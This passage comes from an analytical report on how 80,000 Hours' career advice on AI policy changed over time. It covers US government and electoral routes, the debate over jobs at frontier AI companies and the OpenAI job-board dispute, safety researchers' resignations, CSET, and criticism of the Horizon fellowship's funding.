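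Klein also wanted more organisations in Washington, and didn't think they had to be big. He described a cryptocurrency nonprofit with perhaps six to a dozen staff that suddenly became important when Congress took up the subject, because it had already been building relationships there. His AI example was weaker, because he credited Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with hosting Schumer's speech, and Wiblin had to insert a correction that the host was the similarly named Center for Strategic and International Studies. Klein's evidence for the general point was his long experience of covering Congress and cases he picked from memory.

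Wiblin said the neglect arose because most people worried about AI had, until recently, been extremely pessimistic about government playing a useful role, which he called "a massive blunder". 80,000 Hours had not quite made this mistake itself, since it had recommended government jobs for years, but its 2019 article had treated them as preparation for a distant future. Klein suspected a simpler cause, that people who love AI would rather live near the companies in San Francisco. He thought people were "not that afraid" if they would devote their lives to the problem but not live in Washington.

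All this advice assumed fairly gradual progress. If AI improved explosively, Klein said, policy would lag so far behind that there might be few good options. Yet the article 80,000 Hours revised that month suggests that readers might focus on sudden or unexpected breakthroughs. Both could be right if a sudden breakthrough makes a decision more important but leaves almost no time to influence it. A reader would then need to be in place, with a proposal written, before the breakthrough.

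### Choosing a workplace: the November 2025 guide

*The US AI policy landscape* came out on 17 November 2025, and 80,000 Hours added a note to the older article directing readers to it. Where the older article mainly argues for entering government, the guide assumes that the reader has decided to work on US policy and needs to know where. It gives five rules:

- **Build career capital first.** Ask whom a job would let you meet, what you would learn, which skills you would gain and how good a credential it would be.
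- **Work backwards from an issue.** Someone most worried about catastrophic misuse might work on liability or insurance. Someone worried about AI taking control from people might work on safety tests before release.
- **Look for power.** An office may have formal power, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does over chip exports, or informal power, as a White House office does when it steers agencies it can't command.
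- **Prepare for policy windows.** Be ready before an issue becomes urgent.
- **Consider personal fit.** A congressional office suits people who like speed and variety, while a think tank suits those who prefer long research projects.

A policy window is a period in which a change that had seemed impossible becomes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1906, it passed meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry. But restrictions on cigarette advertising came years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Nobody can schedule policy windows, so 80,000 Hours advised people to acquire expertise and contacts early and stay flexible about where to use them. When COVID-19 arrived, long-serving biosecurity specialists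 very quickly became trusted advisers, and people who switched to the subject then were often too late.

This is close to what Klein had said, and to what Flynn had said in 2017 about mobilising at short notice. But bad laws can also pass in these windows. Six weeks is very little time to examine a surveillance law, and the guide's examples show how quickly Congress acted, not how well it legislated. If the best-prepared proposal wins, preparation helps people with harmful ideas as much as anyone else. That strengthens the case for doing the detailed work beforehand and for having people in government who can stop a harmful proposal.

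*The US AI policy landscape* leans the opposite way from the 2023 revision on career capital. It warns beginners against "tunnel vision on AI policy roles" and says that a congressional intern, despite spending much of the time answering phones, may learn more useful things than someone in an AI job with fewer contacts. It makes an exception for readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. It advises them to turn to AI earlier and to prefer a short or part-time master's to a long law degree or doctorate, and suggests they might also seek a congressional job that needs only a bachelor's degree.

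The exception may cover a good share of the guide's readers, since 80,000 Hours says that many people think the best time to act is before AI becomes very powerful, "which may be quite soon". Three to five years from publication is November 2028 to November 2030. Somebody who started a three-year law degree in autumn 2026 would finish in mid-2029, partway through that period, and somebody who started a five-year doctorate would finish after it ended. The older article had put law degrees from Yale and Harvard near the top of its list of credentials. They are still good credentials, but a reader who wants to act soon might not get to use them in time.

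The guide then recommends particular places in the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy organisations. A president can act within hours, but a successor can undo an order just as fast. George W. Bush ordered sanctions on terrorist groups 12 days after the 2001 attacks. The guide also describes how Biden turned Donald Trump's blacklisting of individual Chinese firms into broad controls on advanced chips, and how Trump rolled the broad controls back in 2025. Congress is slow and passes most measures as part of bills that have to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill, but what it enacts tends to last. Someone who worries more about reversal than about locking in a mistake therefore has some reason to prefer Congress to the White House.

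### From a shortage of ideas to a shortage of implementers

In 2017, Brundage put research first because there was so little worth promoting. In its 2026 career review of AI policy jobs in the US government, 80,000 Hours calls implementation "often a bigger bottleneck" than good ideas. Implementation here means getting the details right, handling rivalry between agencies, and drafting language that holds up.

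These views are compatible, because nine years separate them. Brundage expected practitioners to become crucial once there was something to put into practice, and by 2026 there were bills, state laws and export controls to work on. The number of good policies in force is roughly the number of good proposals multiplied by the share that officials adopt and carry out properly. Doubling either number doubles the result, so someone choosing a career needs to know which would be easier to raise. In 2017 it was plainly the number of proposals, which was close to zero. In 2026 it is less obvious, and 80,000 Hours offers no estimate.

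Its main example, Congress's opioid laws, is inconclusive. Administering prescription laws better wouldn't have stopped deaths from illegally made fentanyl. Congress needed a different policy, or one that could adapt, and that is as much a problem of ideas as of execution.

A case in 80,000 Hours' review of advocacy supports the claim better. When OpenAI tried to convert from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated under powers they already had, so no new legislation was needed. Outside groups briefed them on what was at stake, and 80,000 Hours reports that the attorneys general imposed several legal controls and safeguards. The outcome depended on officials with authority understanding the problem and being willing to act.

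The emphasis on implementation also makes junior jobs look better. The review argues that people in fairly junior posts can make a big difference because decision-makers defer to expert staff. It does not repeat the older article's warning that the median entrant will have little impact, though it says the path to influence is long. It keeps the older article's advice against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step. It gives more attention to state governments, because they move faster than the federal government and their jobs attract less competition, though a federal law could override their work.

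The advice on defence has moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 Jack Clark urged more people to work on AI in the military. The 2026 review still lists the Defense Department, but says there is "significant potential for harm here", without describing the harm, and that 80,000 Hours hasn't recommended many jobs there. Clark would presumably reply that the military will use AI whether or not cautious people work there.

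### Campaigns and elected office

80,000 Hours suggests campaign work as one way into government, because winning candidates often hire their campaign staff. Its career review *US electoral politics* discusses the idea in full. The review probably dates from March 2026, when 80,000 Hours added a career review to its pages on politics. It covers both running for office and helping others win, and rates electoral work "recommended", a grade above advocacy.

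The argument begins with close elections, whose results a slightly better campaign could have changed. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and officials settled control of Virginia's lower house in 2017 by drawing lots after a tie. Individual politicians matter even in safe seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, represented a safely Democratic district where another Democrat might have ignored AI or opposed the bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from a safe California seat, has a master's degree in AI and later chaired a bipartisan House task force on it. In recent years fewer than 10% of House members had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

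One objection is that elections are zero-sum, so when one side adds talent, the other does too. 80,000 Hours replies that good campaign staff are scarce, that many races are barely contested, and that more thoughtful people in both parties would improve politics whoever won. The last reply is the best one for AI safety, where a gain in one party needn't be a loss for the other. 80,000 Hours also tells readers that they would probably make better officials than the people they replaced, but concedes that anyone who disagrees with it about which problems matter might not share this opinion.

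Campaign work also suits people who expect transformative AI soon, because they can join a campaign within months and see the result within a year or two. But according to the same review, junior legislators take years to build influence. Someone who first won a House seat in November 2028 would take office in January 2029 with little seniority, already inside the three-to-five-year period in the November 2025 guide. Speed is therefore a better reason to help elect an established legislator with a record on AI than a newcomer.

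Most candidates lose, as Flynn did in 2022. Running can mean months or years without a salary and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even in a smaller race. Campaign staff jobs pay little and end on election day. Staff may also come to care more about their party than about the problem they went into politics to solve, which 80,000 Hours calls value drift. Working for one party also makes it harder to work for the other later.

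That last drawback is in tension with the warning, in the review of government jobs, against tying AI safety to one ideological camp. Nearly every job in Congress is partisan, and even a donation can close off jobs with the other side. One person can join a party without making the issue partisan, especially if they look for co-sponsors from the other party. But if most of the people who took this advice chose the same party, opponents would find it easier to treat AI safety as that party's cause. The issue still had some nonpartisan standing to lose in 2026. In a *Washington Post* poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 51% of voters trusted neither party on AI, 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans.

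## Advice on taking jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours has always recommended some jobs at AI companies that governments might one day have to restrain. In the version of the 2017 guide now online, Brundage is confident in recommending only safety, ethics, policy and security jobs at DeepMind, and only policy, safety and security jobs at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours has edited the page since 2017, so these limits may be newer than the rest of the guide. The guide is less restrictive in its advice to practitioners. It says that Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI should be "high on your list", because private companies were driving progress in AI and would probably continue to do so.

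80,000 Hours ranked companies even higher in its article on working in the US government, where it generally preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to an equally senior one in Washington. Other passages help explain this preference by noting that private companies do most of the cutting-edge research and that people in policy often move between companies, think tanks and government. But the text now online is the July 2023 revision, so it isn't firm evidence of what 80,000 Hours told readers in 2019. Soon after the first edition came out, Bowerman agreed with Jack Clark that more people should go into government.

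### The June 2023 review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a separate page on the possibility that such jobs do harm. The page, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), began as Benjamin Hilton's review of jobs at "leading AI labs". Its recommendation was "it's complicated", and was the same in March 2026.

Hilton argued for joining partly because people in certain jobs might reduce the danger even if the company as a whole was adding to it. Besides safety researchers, companies needed people to test models for dangerous behaviour, write internal policies and work out what to ask of governments. 80,000 Hours was especially keen on information security, which keeps powerful models from being stolen and misused.

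A careful company might itself also do good, for example by setting safety standards that rivals copy or warning the world about dangers it finds in its own models. It can do most of this only if it stays near the front of the field, so it has to keep building powerful AI. Hilton called this a tightrope and wasn't sure any company was managing to walk it. A careless or unlucky company could attract reckless competitors, or build the system that causes a catastrophe.

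The main argument against joining was that faster AI progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Hilton took several replies to this seriously, including one about "hardware overhang". If research slows down while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, developers may later be able to make a sudden leap in capability, with little time to study the models in between. Hilton still guessed that advancing AI's capabilities was "probably harmful" on the whole, though he thought that many of the jobs that do so, especially junior ones, were harmless or even beneficial.

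He thought career capital mattered more than any of this for people early in their careers, because a junior employee has little effect either way. The companies taught scarce skills and had excellent reputations. But he advised people to avoid jobs that made it cheaper to train very large models, and jobs in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, unless they felt "awesome" about the company. He also recommended having enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months, so that quitting was a real option.

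One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum compared working at an AI company to working for an oil company, or on the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10%. This reader wanted people to pressure AI companies from outside. The reply was that a careful AI project might greatly reduce the risk of extinction, which nobody would say of an oil company. That distinction is fair, but it depends on such a project existing, and 80,000 Hours declined to say which company it might be. Another reader complained about this, since the advice to join only a company one trusts is of little use to someone who can't tell which company to trust.

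### Eleven anonymous experts

80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI's capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers without names.

They disagreed about nearly everything. One wrote that there was no plan for stopping artificial general intelligence (AGI) from destroying the world, and that it was unacceptable to publish advances or make AI look like a profitable business. Another thought capabilities work mainly hastened everyone's destruction, and gave an example. Suppose that humanity would last five years after inventing AGI, and that some safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one. If AGI arrives in 10 years, researchers working at a steady rate will have solved half the problem and will need five more years, which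 is just enough time. If AGI arrives in eight years, they will need six more years but have only five.

At the other extreme, one respondent pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would therefore add about 1/6,000 to the field's efforts, while a person worried about AI could learn a great deal on the job and perhaps lead safety work later. That fraction is probably too small, because most of those authors weren't training the largest models. One more good engineer at a company training them would have added a larger share of the work that mattered.

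Several others took intermediate positions. One listed six considerations of similar weight that pointed in different directions, and concluded that nobody should be confident. Another thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project was harmful, and suggested asking whether the project removed an obstacle to AGI, as making large models cheaper to train might.

Respondents agreed more on two practical points. First, even the two harshest would accept some jobs if the employer kept its discoveries secret, and the one who distrusted the label also thought that publication made matters worse. Second, two of the more moderate respondents warned that people's opinions drift towards those of their colleagues. One had noticed that people at AI companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy. The other imagined someone who joins a company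 to learn, makes friends there and ends up thinking the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

80,000 Hours chose these people knowing they held a range of views, so their answers can't be used to estimate how common each view was in the field. But the answers show that people's views on taking these jobs depended on more than whether they feared AI.

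### The August 2024 update

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Arden Koehler (2024) wrote that 80,000 Hours had decided in May to revise the review because the past year's events had made it more worried about these jobs. Most of the events Koehler described were at OpenAI. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff then resigned, reportedly because their team never got the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised. Until May 2024, OpenAI had also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed.

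The agreements also make the 2023 review less reliable. When Hilton judged that OpenAI seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", some of the people best placed to contradict him risked losing their shares if they did.

In a May 2024 copy of *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the summary is unchanged except that "company" replaces "lab", and 80,000 Hours made more substantial changes in August.

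| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a high potential for good | "Many" | "Some" |
| Influencing the company's approach to safety | One of the three main advantages | A bonus, but not a good main reason to join |
| Jobs to avoid unless one trusts the company | Training efficiency, marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | The "vast majority", including design, sales, HR and operations |
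| The leading companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem inclined towards safety | The same three have expressed concern about catastrophe, but there are specific doubts about OpenAI |
| Money | A reason to have savings | Also a "golden handcuff" that can keep people from leaving |

80,000 Hours told its newsletter subscribers that there was "a very real danger" that most jobs at AI companies speed up progress towards powerful AI before adequate safety measures exist. In 2023 it had advised against only a short list of jobs, but it now advised against most of them, with exceptions mainly in safety research, security, some kinds of governance, and the design of company safety policies. This gave cautious engineers who wanted to build skills more reason to look elsewhere, though 80,000 Hours still thought that, for many people, the companies offered some of the best career capital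 in AI safety.

Even the recommended jobs can speed up AI development. The review's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers regard it as a way to control models, but it also made them much more useful, and so arguably brought more money and effort into the field. 80,000 Hours guessed that a lot of such research still reduced risk overall, but acknowledged that people disagreed strongly about which research did.

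The new version also rejected the popular excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway. It argued that the person a company hires is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent. Todd had used similar reasoning in 2017 to defend the value of the good jobs that 80,000 Hours helped people get, so it would have been hard to reject it consistently for harmful jobs.

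The evidence that a company can be a force for good was thin. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying stricter safeguards to more capable models seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. 80,000 Hours also credits companies with helping to bring about President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. The company policies have lasted better than the order, but it is much easier for a company to copy a policy document than to stop a profitable release.

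80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies it was assessing. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection is a good reason to rely more on 80,000 Hours' arguments than on its impressions of particular companies, though it doesn't show that the funder influenced the advice.

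### The dispute over the job board

The review left readers to judge each job for themselves. Listings on the job board are too short to discuss risks at length. Raemon called on 80,000 Hours and similar groups to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (3 July 2024).

Raemon cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power, its secret agreements, and former board member Helen Toner's account of Altman misleading the board. Two waves of safety staff had already left, so newcomers seemed unlikely to change the company from within. Raemon accepted that a few people with the right skills and a clear plan might still do good there, but thought such a risky choice needed far more context than a job board could give. Raemon wanted OpenAI to earn back its place on the job board through actions that required real sacrifice, such as a change of leadership,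 because it could easily announce a new safety team and do the minimum.

Conor Barnes, who managed the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing an existential catastrophe. But he said a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. The job board existed to help people find work on important problems, or build career capital for it, and some of that work was at organisations whose missions he disagreed with. After the previous month's news, he had cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. OpenAI's listings, like those of DeepMind and Anthropic, also had a note linking to the review of company jobs.

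Raemon didn't press the point about security jobs but doubted that jobs labelled "safety" were really safety work. Raemon thought OpenAI could call almost anything alignment, and saw a 60% chance that one current vacancy was mostly ordinary product improvement under that name. Barnes said that he judged each team by its description and did not expect the descriptions to be outright lies. He would reconsider if a team's published research didn't match its description. This test is sensible but slow, because the research may appear a year or more after someone has taken the job, and it can't be applied if the company chooses not to publish.

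Another commenter argued that anyone capable of important safety research already knew OpenAI existed, so the listings would mainly persuade people who were hesitating, by giving them 80,000 Hours' approval. Barnes later reworded the disclaimers so that readers would be less likely to infer endorsement. The critics had the better argument about what a listing means, because 80,000 Hours picks jobs for their impact and readers will reasonably treat a listing as a recommendation. But a recommendation can still be right. For example, a security engineer who keeps a dangerous model from being stolen does good whatever the company's leaders are like.

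A later critic on the Forum thought that 80,000 Hours had damaged academia by approving jobs at AI companies. In the critic's view, ethically motivated people who might once have accepted low pay and insecure academic posts now joined the companies, leaving fewer independent experts to criticise them or advise governments. The critic wanted the job board to flag the riskiest jobs or put them in a separate category. This harm doesn't appear in an assessment of any single job, because each person who leaves a university makes only a small difference.

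### Resignations and Bengio's call

By 2026 the review linked to Joe Carlsmith's essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), in which he announced that he was leaving 80,000 Hours' main funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The following year, several people left AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) wrote that he was moving to METR, an independent evaluator. He thought politicians would never find the will to restrain AI while only the companies could see how fast it was advancing. He wanted companies to report more of their safety incidents and submit to independent assessment. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were frightened by what they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

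Benton wrote sooner than he had planned because another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned on 9 September with a warning about human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter to the people he had trained or influenced. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He thought that safety teams were not slowing the AI race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He didn't condemn people who stayed, and accepted that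 they had far more information and resources than outsiders. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and just tried to make their own part of it safe.

Bengio was warning these people but also recruiting them for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, which was about to receive more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His experience of motivated reasoning is a good reason for employees to question their own motives, but it doesn't show that LawZero would make better use of their skills. According to the notes to the podcast episode *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, critics fear that his approach will arrive too late to matter because the leading models are advancing so quickly and are so expensive to match.

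The effect of his advice also depends on how many people take it. If one careful researcher resigns, the company replaces them with someone who may be less careful, but if hundreds resign, it may have to change course. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, which shows how powerful such a threat can be. However, they were defending their chief executive, and another large company was ready to hire them. Safety staff are a much smaller group, and their departure might matter less to a company under pressure to release its next model.

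80,000 Hours does not appear to have replied to Bengio publicly. Its advice conflicted with his, because he wanted people to leave the safety jobs that it most recommended at these companies. The two still had something in common. The podcast episode, recorded that April, had directed listeners to LawZero vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. That autumn, Wiblin praised people who make trouble for AI companies, including employees who object from inside, which they can do only if they stay.

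### Expertise and the freedom to use it

A job at an AI company can be useful preparation for working on regulation, because officials need people who know what the models can do and which safety measures are practical, and few people learn this elsewhere. But the job may also make it harder to tell officials things the company doesn't want them to hear.

Some of the limits are contractual. OpenAI dropped its secret agreements after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours warned that companies might still find ways to pressure former staff. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a Forum post that advises against joining any leading AI company, adds that a researcher might be forbidden to take an important safety discovery elsewhere. Other limits are financial. Employees usually receive shares, which could lose value if a strict law passed, and a government or independent evaluator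 may hesitate to hire someone who still owns them.

Most of 80,000 Hours' precautions address the least visible limit, a person's own judgement. They include keeping friends outside the company, staying in touch with people who worry about AI, and being ready to quit. These are sensible, but they don't include checking, before accepting an offer, what one will be allowed to say after leaving, which may matter as much as the salary for a future advocate.

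Current employees of AI companies can sometimes speak out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that companies may be racing towards catastrophe, which had not happened after earlier resignations. But agreeing with a warning about the whole industry is easier than campaigning for a particular law that one's employer opposes, especially when chief executives are also calling for a slowdown. Carlsmith showed his essay to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it. He said that he was speaking only for himself, and nothing suggests that they changed the text, but an independent critic wouldn't normally show it to a company first.

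People who work on policy inside a company face the conflict most directly. 80,000 Hours thinks they often do useful work, but notes that they are helping a company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. They may get a good rule passed because the company supports it, but they would find it hard to campaign for a halt, as Fenwick had pointed out.

One way round this is to learn at a company and then leave to argue in public. Brundage did so after six years at OpenAI, and Benton is trying something similar at METR. If a few years at a company would double the value of a person's later work on regulation, then on that count alone the job is worth taking only if there is a better than even chance that they will leave and speak freely afterwards. Nobody has good figures for that chance. Brundage and Benton are easy to find because they left and wrote about it, while people who meant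 to leave but stayed have no reason to publish an essay.

Leaving also has a disadvantage, since former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly because AI is advancing so fast, and outsiders see or publish only what a company allows, as METR found at Anthropic. Benton's proposals for compulsory reporting would reduce this disadvantage. They would also make company jobs less necessary for people who want to influence policy, because officials could learn from the reports some of what they now have to learn from insiders.

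## Think tanks and fellowships in Washington

Think tanks and fellowships were among the routes into government that 80,000 Hours recommended. They let people learn in Washington rather than at an AI company, where a job can teach them a great deal about AI but limit what they can say about it later. Two organisations that Open Philanthropy helped to start illustrate the results so far.

### A new think tank at Georgetown

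The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019, funded partly by a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest the foundation had made. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, described it that July in a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). She thought CSET was able to start because officials wanted to understand AI but had no time to study it. It also helped that Georgetown was well regarded in security circles, and that Jason Matheny was free to lead CSET. Matheny had run IARPA, which funds new technology for the American intelligence agencies.

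CSET aimed to advise on policy and to train people who would later work in government. Its analysts asked officials what they needed to know, spent several months on each question, and used the finished reports to get meetings. A separate data team collected research papers, investment records, job adverts and CVs, because CSET believed that intelligence agencies overlook public material. One early project was about how the United States could attract and keep AI researchers. Congress was deadlocked on immigration, so CSET looked for changes that agencies could make on their own. It also urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a national test bed for AI and to write technical standards for safety.

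Flynn had wanted strategy researchers to clear up the big questions before anyone proposed policies, but CSET had recommendations within six months. Toner thought overworked officials needed someone to set out specific options they could adopt, and she didn't expect most of CSET's value to come from brilliant new ideas. When Wiblin asked about machines that could reason generally, she said she read about them at weekends, not as part of her day job, and that Washington had a healthy scepticism about them. Open Philanthropy's largest grant therefore paid mostly for work on near-term questions. It could help with advanced AI only indirectly, by having people in place whom officials already trusted when the harder decisions came.

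It is difficult to say how much influence CSET has had. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced it to listeners as possibly the most influential think tank on AI and security, but that is a friendly judgement from an organisation with the same main funder. Wiblin had disclosed the shared donor at the start of the 2019 interview. NIST did later house a federal body that tests AI models, but by then many other people had asked for something similar, and nobody can separate CSET's influence from theirs.

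### Toner's route and her advice

80,000 Hours used Toner as one of two examples in its 2021 career profile. She studied chemical engineering in Melbourne, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, and began working on AI policy full time in 2016, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. During nine months in Beijing, she studied Chinese for 20 hours a week and heard about the job at CSET. She had never worked for the US government and was only about to start a master's degree in security studies. She is now CSET's executive director.

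Her career shows that an outsider could rise quickly in a new field. It is weak evidence that 80,000 Hours' advice works, because she was already in AI policy a year before 80,000 Hours published its guide to the subject. Open Philanthropy also employed her and then funded her next employer. Readers who prepared as she did would still have lacked her early place in that network.

In the 2019 interview, she told people to take an online course in machine learning and then "marinate in the national security world" until they understood what worried people there. Few jobs combined AI and security, but few people knew both subjects, so anyone who did would be a strong candidate when jobs appeared. Until then, people could specialise in a neighbouring field with more vacancies, such as cybersecurity. She thought they would need some kind of graduate degree and should look for summer internships,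 even dull ones. Almost any government job would teach them how decisions were made. Officials were frustrated by outsiders who said "the State Department should" do something without knowing who would have to approve it or what those people wanted.

Wiblin raised the objection he heard most often, that policy is too chaotic for anyone to affect it reliably. Toner agreed that this ruled out grand plans with many steps, but thought people still had plenty of room to improve decisions slightly by having different considerations in mind. Her example, which she called grandiose, was Robert Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis, who by one biographer's account influenced the outcome because he thought more about civilians than others in the room. Someone who waits for a moment like that will probably never get one, and Toner said they would most likely look back and feel they hadn't accomplished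 much. This is close to 80,000 Hours' own warning about the median entrant.

She also questioned one of 80,000 Hours' priority paths, becoming a "China specialist". She valued her time in Beijing but thought people should specialise in a narrower subject, such as China's economy or its military policy. Living there could also make it harder to get a security clearance, especially for someone who kept up close friendships with Chinese citizens. She expected her months in China to be a bigger obstacle than her Australian nationality. 80,000 Hours later presented her move to Beijing as part of a model career, although such a move could rule out some of the government jobs it wanted readers to get.

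### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot, who ran CSET's research on the AI workforce, also helped recruit its staff. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and it was safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that he could send the technologists to very few programmes.

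TechCongress, which both Bowerman and Toner had recommended, places technologists in congressional offices. The Horizon fellowship, which Zwetsloot started, sends people to federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. It accepts historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers if they know a technology well.

Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time remote training in how the government works and how to write for officials. They then approach possible hosts, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Once a fellow and a host agree, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for people starting in 2027. Junior fellows, usually with under three years' experience, get $78,000 a year and spend six months at a think tank. Fellows with more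 experience or a doctorate get $130,000 for a year, which they may be able to renew. Fellows at a new senior level, typically with at least 12 years' experience, get $190,000 or more.

The senior level partly addresses a criticism of 80,000 Hours' work that the organisation recorded in 2018. Many people had told it that the fields it cared about had a greater shortage of senior staff than of the young graduates it mostly attracted.

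Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class. Zwetsloot then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as an independent nonprofit. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to the institute from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest share, $11.8 million (39%), came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who also back Open Philanthropy. The couple's share could be higher, because another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for individual donors whom the filings don't identify.

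Horizon has grown quickly. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a January job advert, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022 and 35 more due to start in 2026. Horizon also began a part-time career programme in 2025, with grants of up to $100,000 for people trying to enter AI policy, and more than 60 people had taken part by January. That summer it advertised a faster fellowship for experienced people willing to work on AI security in the executive branch. Opportunity Desk carried the call, which described a shortage of government staff who understood AI and cybersecurity.

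### Politico's charge

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had just published a plan for licensing AI, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules.

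Many of Politico's sources saw this as a conflict of interest, since the funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and was paying people who advised on how to regulate those companies. Critics also feared that the network was turning Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately.

Open Philanthropy did have ties to leading AI companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and one of its founders was married to Anthropic's president. The second objection is harder to reconcile with Blumenthal's licensing plan, which would have restricted the leading companies directly, although critics of licensing could answer that it keeps out smaller rivals. In August 2023, 80,000 Hours had treated Blumenthal's warnings about AI as a sign that Washington was becoming receptive. Politico's reporting raises the possibility that the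 network had helped to create this receptiveness, but a fellow's presence in Blumenthal's office doesn't show who prompted his remarks.

Lazzaro described the influence as covert and compared it with federal lobbying by five large technology companies, which spent nearly $69 million on it in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Comparing spending understates the influence a fellowship can have, because fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings. "Covert" is too strong a word for how Horizon operates now, since it publishes its fellows' placements.

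Zwetsloot replied to such criticism in his interview with the Chronicle that November. He said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning, Horizon took no positions on policy, and fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon turned down money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on auditing AI tools for fairness, and one had helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. He added that some people who had worked at AI companies were quite critical of them.

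A funder that wants more officials to worry about catastrophe could still have influence through selection, since it doesn't need to instruct anyone if the people who apply already worry about it. Horizon says it doesn't screen for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. But Horizon's defence is in tension with 80,000 Hours' reason for sending people into government, which was that someone with different priorities would make different decisions. Fellows who only carry out their hosts' wishes add skill but little concern for the long term, and if fellows do change what their hosts want, the critics are right that it matters who pays them.

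The argument came up again two years later over computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows whose published profiles mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that would give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write the rules.

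"Industry" seems the wrong word here, since export controls reduce chipmakers' sales. The funder's interest in these rules seems to come more from belief than from profit. A voter may still object to a private foundation paying a senator's staff, whatever its motives, but the practice is legal and members of both parties use it. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

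### Who moved whom

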